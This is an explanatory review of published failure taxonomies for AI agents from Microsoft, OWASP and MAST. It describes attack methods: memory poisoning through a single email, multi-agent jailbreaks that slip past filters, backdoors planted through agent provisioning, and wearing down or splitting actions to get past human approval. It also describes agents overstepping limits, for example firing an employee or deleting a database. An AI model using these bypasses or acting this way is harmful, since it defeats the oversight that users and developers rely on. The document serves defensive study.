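# Published taxonomies of failure in AI agents and multi-agent systems

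## What these taxonomies classify and how they were made

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on its surroundings. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that divide a task and exchange messages. Since 2025 several organisations have published taxonomies of how these systems fail. Each taxonomy is a list of named failures with definitions, which developers can check a design against and researchers can use to label what went wrong in a run. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published one in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has issued a catalogue of threats to agents and a ranked list of the ten top risks. A team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley built the Multi-Agent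 System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by reading records of agents at work.

These taxonomies classify different things and rest on different kinds of evidence, so matching their categories by name soon leads to mistakes.

### An email assistant made of two agents

Suppose an office worker's email assistant consists of two agents. A reader agent opens each incoming message and works out whether it needs a reply. If it does, the reader passes a note to a writer agent, which drafts and sends the reply.

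Language models produce only text, so the agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "search the mailbox" or "send this message to this address", that ordinary software carries out. The agents also share a memory, a store of notes that persists from one message to the next. The assistant asks the user to confirm a message before it leaves the company, which is a human approval step, often called "human-in-the-loop". A trace is the full record of one run, including every message between the agents, every tool call and every result.

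Suppose an outsider emails a routine question about some documentation and includes a sentence asking that all future replies about the company's code also go, secretly, to an outside address. The reader agent can't reliably distinguish text it should process from instructions it should follow, and it treats the sentence as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection or XPIA. If the agent also saves the sentence to memory, the attack can continue after the email has been handled, which is called memory poisoning. When a colleague asks about the code weeks later, the writer agent consults its notes and sends a copy of the answer to the outsider.

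*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the April 2025 Microsoft white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, reports a test of a memory-poisoning attack on an email assistant. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had tools to read and write its own memory. The team sent it one poisoned email and then 30 test messages, ten of which concerned internal code and called for a reply. The assistant forwarded four of those ten to the attacker's address and answered the other six without checking its memory. The team then rewrote its standing instructions to encourage it to check memory before replying, a change any developer might make for ordinary reasons, and the attack worked more than 80% of the time. The assistant still handled unrelated mail correctly. Ten messages is a small sample, but the results show fairly clearly that the attack depends on the assistant checking its memory.

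### Cause, failure mode, component and harm

A taxonomy could sort that incident by any of four things:

- The cause is whatever set the failure off. Here it is an outsider's email, so the failure is attack-caused; others are accidental.
- The failure mode is the recurring way in which the system goes wrong: the agent stores an instruction from an untrusted source and later acts on it.
- The component is the place where this happens, in this case the memory and the tool that writes to it.
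- The harm is what follows for somebody. Confidential correspondence reaches an outsider.

These vary independently. In another scenario that Bryan and colleagues describe, an assistant picks a sensitive document and several addresses and asks for approval to send. The user sees only a request to let the agent send an email, without the recipients or the content, and agrees. The document then reaches people who should not have it. The harm is much the same as before, but nobody attacked the system, the weak component is the approval screen, and the failure mode is consent without the information needed to give it. The remedy also differs, since checking what goes into memory would not have prevented this.

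One cause can also lead to several failure modes. An attacker who gets instructions into the assistant might, instead of altering its memory, make it request approval for a malicious action so often that the user gets tired of the requests and accepts one without reading it.

None of the published documents classifies by only one of the four. Bryan and colleagues come fairly close by classifying failure modes and listing eight effects separately, including denial of service, user harm and loss of knowledge. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) catalogues threats, each of which usually combines an attacker's act with the component it exploits. But one entry, on misaligned and deceptive behaviour, covers harmful strategies that an agent develops without malicious input.

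*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MAST, counts a run as a failure when the system does not achieve its intended task objectives. Taken literally, that definition excludes the poisoned assistant, which completed its task of answering the colleague's question but also leaked the answer.

### The security lists that came before

The security-focused taxonomies begin in November 2019 with *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), which catalogued 17 failures for Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It sorts them by cause into 11 that an adversary brings about and six that happen without one. This early taxonomy already mixed different kinds of categories. On a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, observed that some entries described faulty software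 components while others described steps in developing them, which would be causes of the faults. The last entry, "Incomplete testing", fits this criticism because it describes a development step.

Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020 with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and 11 other contributors, according to its *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that they based it on ATT&CK, MITRE's existing framework for describing cyberattacks. The matrix covered only security failures, leaving out the accidental failures in the 2019 list. It has since become MITRE ATLAS, as Microsoft noted when it announced its agent taxonomy. OWASP meanwhile drew up a top ten for applications built on language models, which included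 an entry on "excessive agency". In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) recall that once agents arrived, the project felt it had to cover the subject in more depth.

### Building from above

Most of these lists come from expert threat modelling. OWASP describes this as a structured, repeatable process in which a team defines what it is building, asks how that could fail, decides on countermeasures, and checks whether the work was thorough enough. The team draws a diagram of the system and goes through it part by part. For the email assistant, they would ask what happens if a stranger can write to the memory, if someone forges a note from the reader agent to the writer agent, or if hundreds of approval requests arrive. Each answer is a candidate category, and the team can produce it before the assistant is built.

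OWASP's contributors worked from a reference architecture (a generic diagram of an agent with its model, tools and memory) and drew on earlier taxonomies from research and industry. Microsoft's team interviewed outside developers and broke agents down into five capabilities: autonomy, observing the environment, acting on it, memory and collaboration. They then tested existing systems, reviewed code and threat models, and considered designs researchers were still developing.

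This method can identify a failure before anyone has suffered it, but it cannot measure how often the failure occurs. The April 2025 white paper describes 27 failure modes, from memory poisoning to users forming romantic attachments to an agent, and does not estimate how common any of them is. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls that version "largely forward-looking" and reports that 12 months of attacks on deployed systems confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. The post does not identify the falsified predictions, and it gives frequencies only in words. For example, it reports that red teamers got past human approval steps "at very high frequency". Numbers would help, but they would measure how often skilled attackers succeeded against the systems they chose to test, not how often the same failures occur in everyday use.

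OWASP (2025) drew on real incidents and more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners for its agentic top ten. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced the list, they attached a named incident to six of the ten entries. One incident per entry is enough to show that the failure can happen, but not to support a ranking.

OWASP has since tried to include incident counts in its older list for language-model applications. Cyber Security News reported that, for the August 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave the incident data about a quarter of the weight in the ranking, with practitioners' votes making up the rest. Prompt injection kept first place, although recorded cases are relatively few (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). Practitioners may overrate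 it, or victims, like the user of the poisoned email assistant, may seldom notice it. The incident data cannot show which is true, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

### Building from below

The other method starts from traces, without a list made in advance. Cemri and colleagues had six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent frameworks. The experts labeled each failure they saw, compared labels across systems, and kept reading until they found nothing new. Qualitative researchers call this approach grounded theory.

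Three annotators then independently labelled some of the same traces and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Once the definitions were fixed, the team used an OpenAI model to label 1,642 traces.

This method can measure how common each failure is, which threat modelling cannot. In the MAST data, for example, needless repetition of steps has a prevalence of 15.7%, compared with 1.5% for agents departing from their assigned role. The method can also test whether different readers interpret a category the same way. Neither Microsoft nor OWASP has reported such a test for its lists.

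But the counts describe only this sample. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general assistance, taken from benchmarks in which nobody attacks the system, so memory poisoning could not have appeared, however common it is elsewhere. The paper lists 760 of the 1,642 traces as coming from ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks for writing software, and a different mix of systems would presumably give different percentages. The models in the sample, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all predate the spring of 2025. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that MAST covers every failure. Their experts stopped finding new ones, but they had looked only at those five frameworks on those tasks.

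### The documents compared

OWASP's threat catalogue has grown since its first version in February 2025, which listed 15 threats according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*. The figures below are for current versions unless marked otherwise.

| Publisher and document | Date and current version | Intended reader | Unit classified | Evidence | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI Red Team: agent failure taxonomy by Bryan and colleagues | April 2025; version 2.0, June 2026 | Engineers building agents; security, safety and risk staff | Failure mode | Red teaming, interviews, internal expert review; a further 12 months of red teaming for version 2.0 | 27 in version 1; 7 more added in version 2.0 |
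| OWASP: threats and mitigations | February 2025; version 1.1, December 2025 | Developers, architects, test engineers, security staff | Threat | Expert threat modelling on a reference architecture; earlier taxonomies | 17 |
| OWASP: Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 | December 2025 | Builders, defenders, decision-makers | Security risk | Judgment of more than 100 contributors; incidents as examples | 10 |
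| Berkeley and Intesa Sanpaolo: MAST, by Cemri and colleagues | 2025 | Researchers and developers of multi-agent systems | Failure mode visible in a trace | About 150 traces to build the list; 1,642 labelled with it | 14, in three groups |

The numbers in the last column are a poor measure of coverage. OWASP's list has ten entries because its format is a top ten, and a threat that pairs an attacker with a component may correspond to several of Microsoft's failure modes or to none.

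The expert lists are also less independent than they look in the table. Pete Bryan, who led the Microsoft taxonomy, and his colleagues name OWASP's threat catalogue among the works that influenced their paper. Bryan and a colleague from his red team later sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's top ten. Agreement between Microsoft and OWASP is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups working separately. Overlap between either of them and MAST should count for more, but the MAST traces contain no attackers, so this overlap can only concern failures that also happen by accident.

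## Microsoft's division of failures into safety and security, novel and existing

Microsoft's taxonomy is broader than the other expert lists. It includes hijacked agents and poisoned memory, but also unfair scheduling and companies losing the knowledge to do work they have handed to agents. Bryan and colleagues sort its 27 failure modes by whether they concern safety or security, and by whether they are new with agents or already existed in earlier AI systems.

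### How the team made version 1

The team started from a World Economic Forum definition of agentic AI as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". The definition covers both a single agent that follows fixed steps when a user asks and groups of agents that watch for events and respond without being asked. The team gives the example of a group of agents that monitor security tools, connect new alerts with earlier incidents, and prioritise the cases waiting for human analysts.

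Bryan and colleagues call their method a failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have long used on machinery. The analyst takes each part of a system, asks how it could fail, and traces what would follow. In the two-agent email assistant, for example, the shared memory could store an instruction from a stranger, which could lead to a leaked reply weeks later. Engineers usually also score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection to decide what to fix first. The Microsoft team published no scores, so developers who use the list have to rank the failures themselves.

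The white paper and Microsoft's announcement of the taxonomy give different orders for the work behind it. In the white paper, interviews with outside developers come first, followed by work with other groups at the company, including Microsoft Research, the Security Response Center and the Office of Responsible AI. In the announcement, the red team first catalogued failures from attacks on Microsoft's own agents, then asked colleagues to vet the list, and interviewed outsiders last. It is therefore hard to know how much the interviews shaped the categories, since outsiders who joined at the end could mostly just correct them.

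Neither account gives the number of interviews conducted or systems tested. Bryan and colleagues also don't distinguish the failures they had seen from those they only expected. One agent posing as another, for example, may have happened in a test, or someone may only have suggested it as a threat, which would be much weaker evidence.

The team left out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless using them as agents adds something to the problem. It doesn't claim that the list is exhaustive or that every failure mode applies to every system.

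### What the four labels mean

Bryan and colleagues define a security failure as one that results in a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, the three standard concerns of computer security. This means that secrets get out, the system stops working, or somebody alters its data or behaviour. Their example is an attacker who changes the system's goal.

Microsoft defines a safety failure as one that affects the "responsible implementation of AI" and typically harms users or society at large. Its example is a built-in bias that gives one group of users worse service. The scope of this category comes from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI products.

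Both definitions classify a failure by its result rather than its cause. The 2019 Microsoft and Harvard list instead classified failures by whether an adversary had caused them. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, that list's first author, also co-wrote the 2025 taxonomy, but the white paper doesn't explain the change. Under the 2025 definitions, a security failure can happen without an attacker. In one of the paper's scenarios, data loses the label marking it as classified as agents pass it along a chain, and a user sees information he isn't authorized to see. This is a security failure because confidentiality is lost, even though nobody attacked the system.

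Novel failure modes are unique to agents, and nobody has observed them in other generative AI systems. Many arise in communication between agents. Existing failure modes also occur in other AI systems, but agents make them more likely or more damaging. Hallucination (stating false information as fact) is one example. In the paper's scenario, an agent in charge of laboratory robots acts on a wrong melting point and damages the equipment, whereas a chatbot making the same error would misinform one reader.

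Existing failure modes can be serious. Bryan and colleagues classify indirect prompt injection as existing and call it potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, because agents constantly read outside content and one successful injection can lead to other failures. They also classify memory poisoning as existing, because a few earlier AI systems already had memories.

### The security modes

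The security pillar contains 16 modes, of which six are novel and ten existing.

| Failure mode | Status | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Novel | An attacker gives an existing agent new instructions, or swaps in a model that the attacker controls |
| Agent injection | Novel | An attacker adds a malicious agent to the system |
| Agent impersonation | Novel | A malicious agent poses as one that the other agents already accept |
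| Agent provisioning poisoning | Novel | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
| Agent flow manipulation | Novel | An attacker stops, redirects or reorders the agents' work |
| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Novel | Agents between them produce a text that makes one of them ignore its guardrails |
| Memory poisoning and theft | Existing | An attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory, and the agent follows them whenever it recalls them |
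| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Existing | An attacker plants false or malicious material in a reference source that the agent consults |
| Indirect prompt injection (XPIA) | Existing | An agent obeys instructions hidden in content that it reads |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Existing | An attacker gets around the human approval step, or gets a person to approve something malicious |
| Function compromise and malicious functions | Existing | An attacker takes over a tool, which then does harm directly or feeds the agent new instructions |
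| Incorrect permissions | Existing | An agent has wider access than its users, and an attacker exploits the gap |
| Resource exhaustion | Existing | An attacker makes the agent use so much computing capacity that service suffers for others |
| Insufficient isolation | Existing | An agent's actions reach systems or people outside its intended scope |
| Excessive agency | Existing | An agent with loose instructions takes decisions that nobody expected it to take |
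| Loss of data provenance | Existing | Agents lose track of where data came from as they pass it on |

The novel modes are easy to confuse because most of them end with a malicious agent inside the system, but they differ in how it gets there. Suppose an attacker wants to subvert the email assistant. Rewriting the reader agent's instructions would be agent compromise. Adding a third agent would be injection, and giving that agent the writer's name, so that the reader sends it the notes meant for the writer, would be impersonation.

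Agent provisioning poisoning happens a step earlier. Many companies create agents automatically from a template or a software pipeline, so an attacker who can alter that process doesn't have to tamper with agents individually. In Bryan and colleagues' scenario, the attacker adds a step that appends a backdoor to every new agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user speaks to it). The added text makes the agent misbehave only when a request contains a particular pattern. Each new agent would otherwise look normal, and deleting one would not help because the pipeline would produce another with the same backdoor.

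Injection can also sway a group of agents that decides by consensus. An attacker can add ten more agents with instructions to vote the same way, and no individual agent has to behave unusually.

In agent flow manipulation, an attacker changes the order of events and can do so without altering any agent. Frameworks for running agents often use a keyword to signal that a task is finished. In the paper's scenario, an attacker words a request so that one agent ends its output with that keyword, and the framework shuts the process down early. If the next agent was a security check, the check never runs. An attacker might also cause this through the framework's code or by interfering with the network.

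A jailbreak is a text that makes a model ignore its restrictions, and the usual defence is to filter incoming text for known examples. In a multi-agent jailbreak, an attacker who has worked out how the agents pass messages can get around this filter by sending a harmless-looking request that leads the second-to-last agent to write out the jailbreak in full. The last agent then receives it from inside the system, where no filter checks for it. Bryan and colleagues give the main result as agent compromise, which is another failure mode on their list.

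Among the existing modes, memory poisoning and knowledge base poisoning differ in what the attacker writes to. Memory holds what the agent has stored from earlier work, while a knowledge base holds documents provided for its job. In the paper's example of a poisoned knowledge base, an agent drafts performance reviews from colleagues' feedback, and an employee with access to the feedback store adds flattering entries about himself. The attack works with false information alone, without hidden instructions. The table's heading for memory also includes theft, but the detailed entry covers only poisoning.

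Two human resources scenarios show the difference between incorrect permissions and excessive agency. In the first, an agent reads confidential records and gives staff only a list of tasks, until someone words a request in a way that makes it return the records too. In the second, which involves no attacker, a manager asks an agent with access to every function of the personnel system how to help a struggling employee, and the agent fires the employee.

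### The safety modes

The other 11 modes concern safety. Four are novel and seven existing.

| Failure mode | Status | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-agent responsible-AI issues | Novel | Agents write harmful material to one another, and a user sees it in the output or the logs |
| Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | Novel | An agent that serves several people favours some of them without instructions to do so |
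| Organizational knowledge loss | Novel | An organisation hands work to agents and loses the ability to do it |
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Novel | An agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of people or other systems |
| Insufficient transparency and accountability | Existing | Nobody can reconstruct how an agent reached a decision, because the system kept too few records |
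| User impersonation | Existing | An agent passes for a human without disclosing that it is an AI |
| Parasocial relationships | Existing | A user forms an attachment to an agent and suffers from it |
| Bias amplification | Existing | An agent absorbs bias from a user or another agent and then reinforces or spreads it |
| Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | Existing | An agent asks for approval without giving the user enough information to decide |
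| Hallucinations | Existing | An agent presents false information as fact |
| Misinterpretation of instructions | Existing | An agent misreads what the user wants and does the wrong thing |

Harms of allocation arise when an agent has to share out something limited. Bryan and colleagues imagine an agent that manages calendars for coworkers around the world. Its designers never specified whose convenience comes first, so the agent falls back on its model's biases and schedules meetings to suit the Americans, leaving people elsewhere to work bad hours. A chatbot that serves one user at a time rarely has to choose between people's interests, which is presumably why the team counted this failure mode as novel even though biased models are not. The designers could have prevented the problem fairly easily by setting an explicit rule.

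Organizational knowledge loss is slower, and no single run of the system would reveal it. Suppose a company lets an agent keep its financial records. Some years later the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody left at the company knows how to produce the accounts by hand or how the agent did it. Fear of this outcome could also make the company feel unable to leave a supplier. Bryan and colleagues point out that people who no longer understand the work can't meaningfully approve an agent's actions, even when the approval request contains all the information they need.

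In the scenarios for prioritization, the agent follows its instructions exactly. One agent, assigned to add new entries to a database, deletes all the old entries to make room when storage runs low. Another, which runs laboratory experiments, produces a harmful compound while people are in the room because its instructions cover only the compound. In misinterpretation of instructions, the agent instead misunderstands its task. For example, a user discussing one record tells the agent to get rid of it, and the agent deletes the whole table.

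The failure mode called "intra-agent RAI (responsible AI) issues" concerns messages between agents. Developers usually filter what a system shows its users but may not filter what the agents write to each other. A user who opens the raw messages to see how the system reached a decision might then find abusive language. Fuller records are also the remedy for another mode, insufficient transparency, so a careless fix for either mode could cause the other.

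User impersonation can cause harm without intent to deceive. In the paper's scenario, a company gives every employee an agent that arranges meetings in the employee's name. A newcomer mistakes one of these agents for the colleague it represents and tells it something important. The agent has no function for handling the information, so nothing happens, and the newcomer doesn't find out why.

### Effects, including misalignment

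Bryan and colleagues keep a separate list of eight effects that these failures can have:

- Agent misalignment, where the agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator does not want.
- Agent action abuse, where an attacker uses the agent's ability to act for a malicious task, while the agent keeps its original purpose as well.
- Agent denial of service, where the system can't do its job, or does it too badly to be usable.
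- Incorrect decision-making, by the system or by a user who relies on it.
- User trust erosion.
- Impact outside the intended environment, good or bad, beyond the boundaries that the creator or user set.
- User harm, whether physical, psychological or of some other kind.
- Knowledge loss, by a person, an organisation or society.

Microsoft treats misalignment as a consequence of other failures, whereas much of the writing on AI safety treats it as the central problem. It can arise by accident, through flaws in the data or the model, or because an attacker manipulated the agent's intent. The poisoned email assistant is a case of action abuse rather than misalignment, because it kept answering colleagues as its owner wanted while also leaking the answers.

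The list of effects is less useful than it could be, because Microsoft attached effects only to the ten novel modes. All six novel security modes have the same six effects, so the effects don't distinguish them. "Impact outside the intended environment" isn't listed for any mode, although insufficient isolation, an existing mode, has almost the same definition. Misalignment is listed only for the six novel security modes, which an attacker causes. The agent that empties a database to make room for new entries is surely doing something its owner doesn't want, but its listed effects are user harm and loss of trust, not misalignment.

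### The memory-poisoning experiment

The only measurements in the white paper come from the attack on the GPT-4o email assistant, which the team built with LangChain and LangGraph, two open-source toolkits for agents. The assistant had procedural memory for how to do things, episodic memory for past events, and semantic memory for facts. The attack planted an instruction in the semantic memory. The assistant then forwarded four of ten relevant replies to an outsider, and over 80% after a change to its system prompt.

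The assistant itself selected what to store in this memory from its mail, and it stored the instruction. The attacker never had access to the memory, and no person approved the storage or the later retrieval.

The test set had ten emails that called for a reply, ten that the assistant should ignore, and ten that it should bring to its owner's attention. The revised system prompt also told the assistant to save new information relevant to its owner's work. With that prompt, the assistant consulted its memory for every reply. Some replies still didn't go to the attacker, so searching its memory was apparently not always enough for the attack to succeed. Bryan and colleagues don't give the number of trials behind the second figure.

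They also varied the planted instruction. When it plainly told the assistant to forward mail, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply. A reworded version made the forwarding much harder to spot, because the assistant answered the sender normally and forwarded the thread afterwards.

The result dates from early 2025 and covers only one model, now old, and one assistant design. It doesn't show how often the same email would work on a current model. But part of the weakness was in the assistant's design. The assistant could write to its own memory from a stranger's message, and nothing checked the entry when it was saved or retrieved.

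The proposed defences are for developers to require outside validation before anything enters memory, check whether a retrieved memory is relevant before the agent acts on it, restrict which agents can read and write which parts, and let users inspect and correct what is stored. Bryan and colleagues did not test any of these on the assistant, so it is unknown how much each would have lowered the success rate, or how much useful memory the assistant would have lost.

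### Version 2.0

Microsoft announced version 2.0 on 4 June 2026 and gave four reasons for it. The first was the rapid spread of open-source agent software. OpenClaw, a framework released in January 2026, gathered more than 336,000 stars on GitHub. A security audit soon after the launch found 512 vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. In the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations leaked credentials, and the marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons, some of them password stealers posing as trading bots.

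The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, had meanwhile come into general use. The public register of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also moved from research into products, and version 1 had no category for them. The last reason was the red team's year of attacks on deployed systems.

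The revision adds seven failure modes:

- In agentic supply chain compromise, an attacker tampers with something that agents load from outside, such as a plugin, a prompt template or the description of a tool. Ordinary supply chain attacks deliver malicious code. Here a few sentences of plain language are enough to change what the agent does.
- Goal hijacking redirects the agent's final goal through instructions that look like part of its legitimate task. The attacker doesn't need full control of the agent.
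- Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to an orchestrator (the agent that hands out tasks), and the orchestrator believes it without checking.
- A computer-use agent visual attack hides instructions in what the agent sees on screen. The text may be too small for a person to read, lie outside the visible part of the window, or sit inside an image.
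- Session context contamination happens within a single long session. An attacker introduces some material early on that biases the agent's later reasoning, and no single step looks suspicious enough to set off a safety control.
- MCP and plugin abuse exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools. For example, a malicious server can override the behaviour of a trusted one connected to the same agent.
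- Capability or architecture disclosure occurs when an agent reveals how it works inside, including the names of its tools, the structure of its system prompt or the rules for when it asks for approval.

Leaking a chatbot's system prompt is mostly embarrassing, but an attacker who obtains an agent's system prompt learns which tools the agent has and what would trigger a request for approval.

Several additions overlap with modes in version 1. Microsoft says goal hijacking separates the attacker's aim from the means of compromise, which the earlier entry on agent compromise didn't do clearly enough. It also says the entry on compromised functions predated the widespread use of MCP. Trust escalation is close to agent impersonation, though a compromised agent can inflate its permissions without posing as another agent. If Microsoft kept all 27 older modes, the seven additions would make 34,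 but it gives no total in its announcement and doesn't say whether it merged or dropped any.

All seven additions concern security, as the announcement describes them. Six involve an attacker manipulating the agent or something it relies on, and the seventh is a loss of confidentiality that helps attackers. Microsoft does not assign the additions to pillars in the announcement, and it explicitly calls only supply chain compromise a novel failure mode.

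The lack of safety additions probably reflects how the evidence was gathered more than how agents behave. Red teamers attack systems, so they find the failures that attacks can cause. A year of that work would not reveal whether a company had lost the ability to keep its own books, or whether a scheduling agent was making some employees' hours worse. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone spent the year looking for such failures, and the safety half of the taxonomy still appears to rest on expert judgment from 2025.

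### What a year of red teaming found

The red team exploited bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure mode. In version 1, Bryan and colleagues expected developers to require approval only for the most important actions, which would make each bypass more damaging. The red team's experience suggests that these remaining checks are also weak.

It got past them in three main ways. It wore users down with repeated requests. In systems where the model judges case by case whether an action needs approval, it steered the model towards not asking. It also broke a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly called for review, although the combined result would have. In several engagements, an outside input such as a document or message led to stolen data or to movement into other systems, and no person did anything after starting the agent.

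Microsoft proposes several defenses against these methods. Fixed rules in ordinary code should decide when to ask for approval, so that nobody can persuade the model to skip it. The system should split a compound action into its parts before showing it to the user, and require stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. It should also generate the request from the tool calls rather than the agent's description of them, because a manipulated agent can make a harmful action sound innocent. This last measure would also help with the accidental failure in version 1 where the user approves an email without seeing its recipients.

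Indirect prompt injection remained the most reliable way to compromise an agent, and the red team often combined it with memory poisoning. After one successful injection, the agent carried the instruction into later sessions by itself. These findings support the 2025 experiment with evidence from systems in use rather than a test assistant.

Contaminating a session and escalating in small steps were both highly effective. They were also hard to detect, because detection required analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. Many of the most damaging attacks began with the agent disclosing its own design, often just because the attackers asked.

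Microsoft's announcement describes these frequencies only in words and gives no number of engagements or systems and no success rate for the attacks. The ranking of human-approval bypass above the rest is therefore the judgment of experienced attackers, and outsiders can't check whether the gap was large or whether the team tried that attack more often.

According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report breaks down 90 days of attacks on AI systems on Azure, the company's cloud service. Malicious links routed through the output of models and tools made up 52%, attempts to jailbreak models or bypass their safety measures 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These are shares of the attacks Microsoft observed, successful or not, and the categories don't match the taxonomy's.

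Bypass of human approval is not among those four categories, perhaps because an attack that wins approval leaves little for monitoring software to detect, or because real attackers so far prefer simpler methods than Microsoft's red team does. Microsoft calls overreliance on human approval "a systemic risk" in the same report, because the AI system itself often decides whether to ask for it.

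## OWASP's lists of security risks for AI agents

OWASP publishes "Top 10" lists for software including web applications, APIs (interfaces that programs use to call one another) and applications built on language models. Each list gives developers a few serious risks to deal with first, and none is a complete classification. OWASP calls its Top 10 for agents "a clear starting point" for the people who build and defend agents. Developers who don't have time to check a design against Microsoft's 27 failure modes can probably check it against these ten risks.

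The Top 10 builds on OWASP's longer catalogue of threats, which is closer to a taxonomy. Some of the ten entries are hard to interpret without the catalogue.

### The threat catalogue and its decision path

In OWASP's reference architecture for the catalogue, a single agent is an application that receives a request in ordinary language, perhaps with files or images, and passes it to one or more language models. The architecture also includes tools, long-term memory and other data sources, such as a vector database, which finds documents by similarity of meaning. The multi-agent version adds messages between agents and sometimes a coordinating agent.

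OWASP worked from this diagram rather than an established threat-modelling method. Methods such as STRIDE were developed for ordinary software and need extending for AI, and OWASP also worried that a formal method would discourage newcomers.

The catalogue leaves out threats that OWASP covers elsewhere, such as the poisoning of reference documents, which belongs to the list for language-model applications. OWASP gives the same reason for leaving out supply chain attacks, but version 1.1 includes them as T17. The revision seems to have added the entry without updating the explanation.

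To help developers find the threats that apply to them, OWASP provides a decision path of six questions.

| Question about the system | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent work out for itself which steps to take? | T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 repudiation and untraceability |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucination attacks |
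| Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 insecure inter-agent protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing and impersonation |
| Does it need people to take part? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation |
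| Does it consist of several interacting agents? | T12 agent communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

The path helps most with simple agents. For the two-agent email assistant, the answer to nearly every question is yes, so its developers would still have to consider almost the whole catalogue. The path can also lead developers to skip a relevant threat. A team whose agents store no memory would answer no to the second question and skip T5, although OWASP explains that false information can also spread through messages between agents.

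Most, but not all, of the threats need an attacker. Untraceability (T8) includes a case where faulty logging leaves an agent in a regulated industry with incomplete records, so nobody can check whether its decisions were lawful. An attacker might also cause this gap on purpose, and the remedy in both cases is better logging.

For defences, OWASP groups its advice into five "playbooks", with separate steps for preventing an attack, detecting it and responding to it.

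A companion guide, OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), applies the catalogue to real multi-agent systems. It uses MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, with foundation models and data at the bottom. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. For example, a poisoned document in the data layer might lead an agent in another layer to misuse a tool.

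According to the *Overview* of a public reference work based on the guide, MAESTRO complements rather than replaces OWASP's threats. The work's *Threat Taxonomy* keeps the 15 original threats and adds 32 more, numbered T16 to T47 and arranged by layer. The new T16 and T17 differ from those in version 1.1 of OWASP's catalogue, so a threat number is ambiguous unless the writer also names the document.

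### How OWASP chose the ten

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications took more than a year to produce. According to OWASP's press release (2025), the 100 or more contributors included researchers, security companies and organisations that use agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, put the number of contributors in the hundreds and report thousands of comments. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) names the American standards institute NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan among the organisations that took part in the public consultation. A review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business also oversaw the work.

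Many people looked at the list, but it is less clear how they picked the entries. Neither the press release nor the launch post mentions a vote, a scoring rule or a count of incidents. Resource overload and untraceability, for example, are threats in the catalogue but have no entry of their own in the Top 10. Some of the people involved work for companies that sell protection for agents. One of these companies, HUMAN, used its endorsement in OWASP's press release to recommend its own product. The risks may still be real, but these companies have an interest in risks that a product can address.

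It is safer to treat the numbers ASI01 to ASI10 as labels than as a ranking. OWASP calls the ten risks the "most critical", but it doesn't state in its announcements or on the list's own page that ASI01 is more serious or more common than ASI10.

The launch post includes a named incident for every entry except identity abuse, insecure communication, cascading failures and trust exploitation. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues write "These are not theoretical risks" about the whole list.

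### Least agency

OWASP's general advice to developers is "least agency". Aikido, a software security company, summarises this as giving an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency builds on least privilege, the older rule that a program should have access only to what its job requires. Auth0, which sells identity software, attributes the move from least privilege to least agency to agents' autonomy, which access rules alone don't limit.

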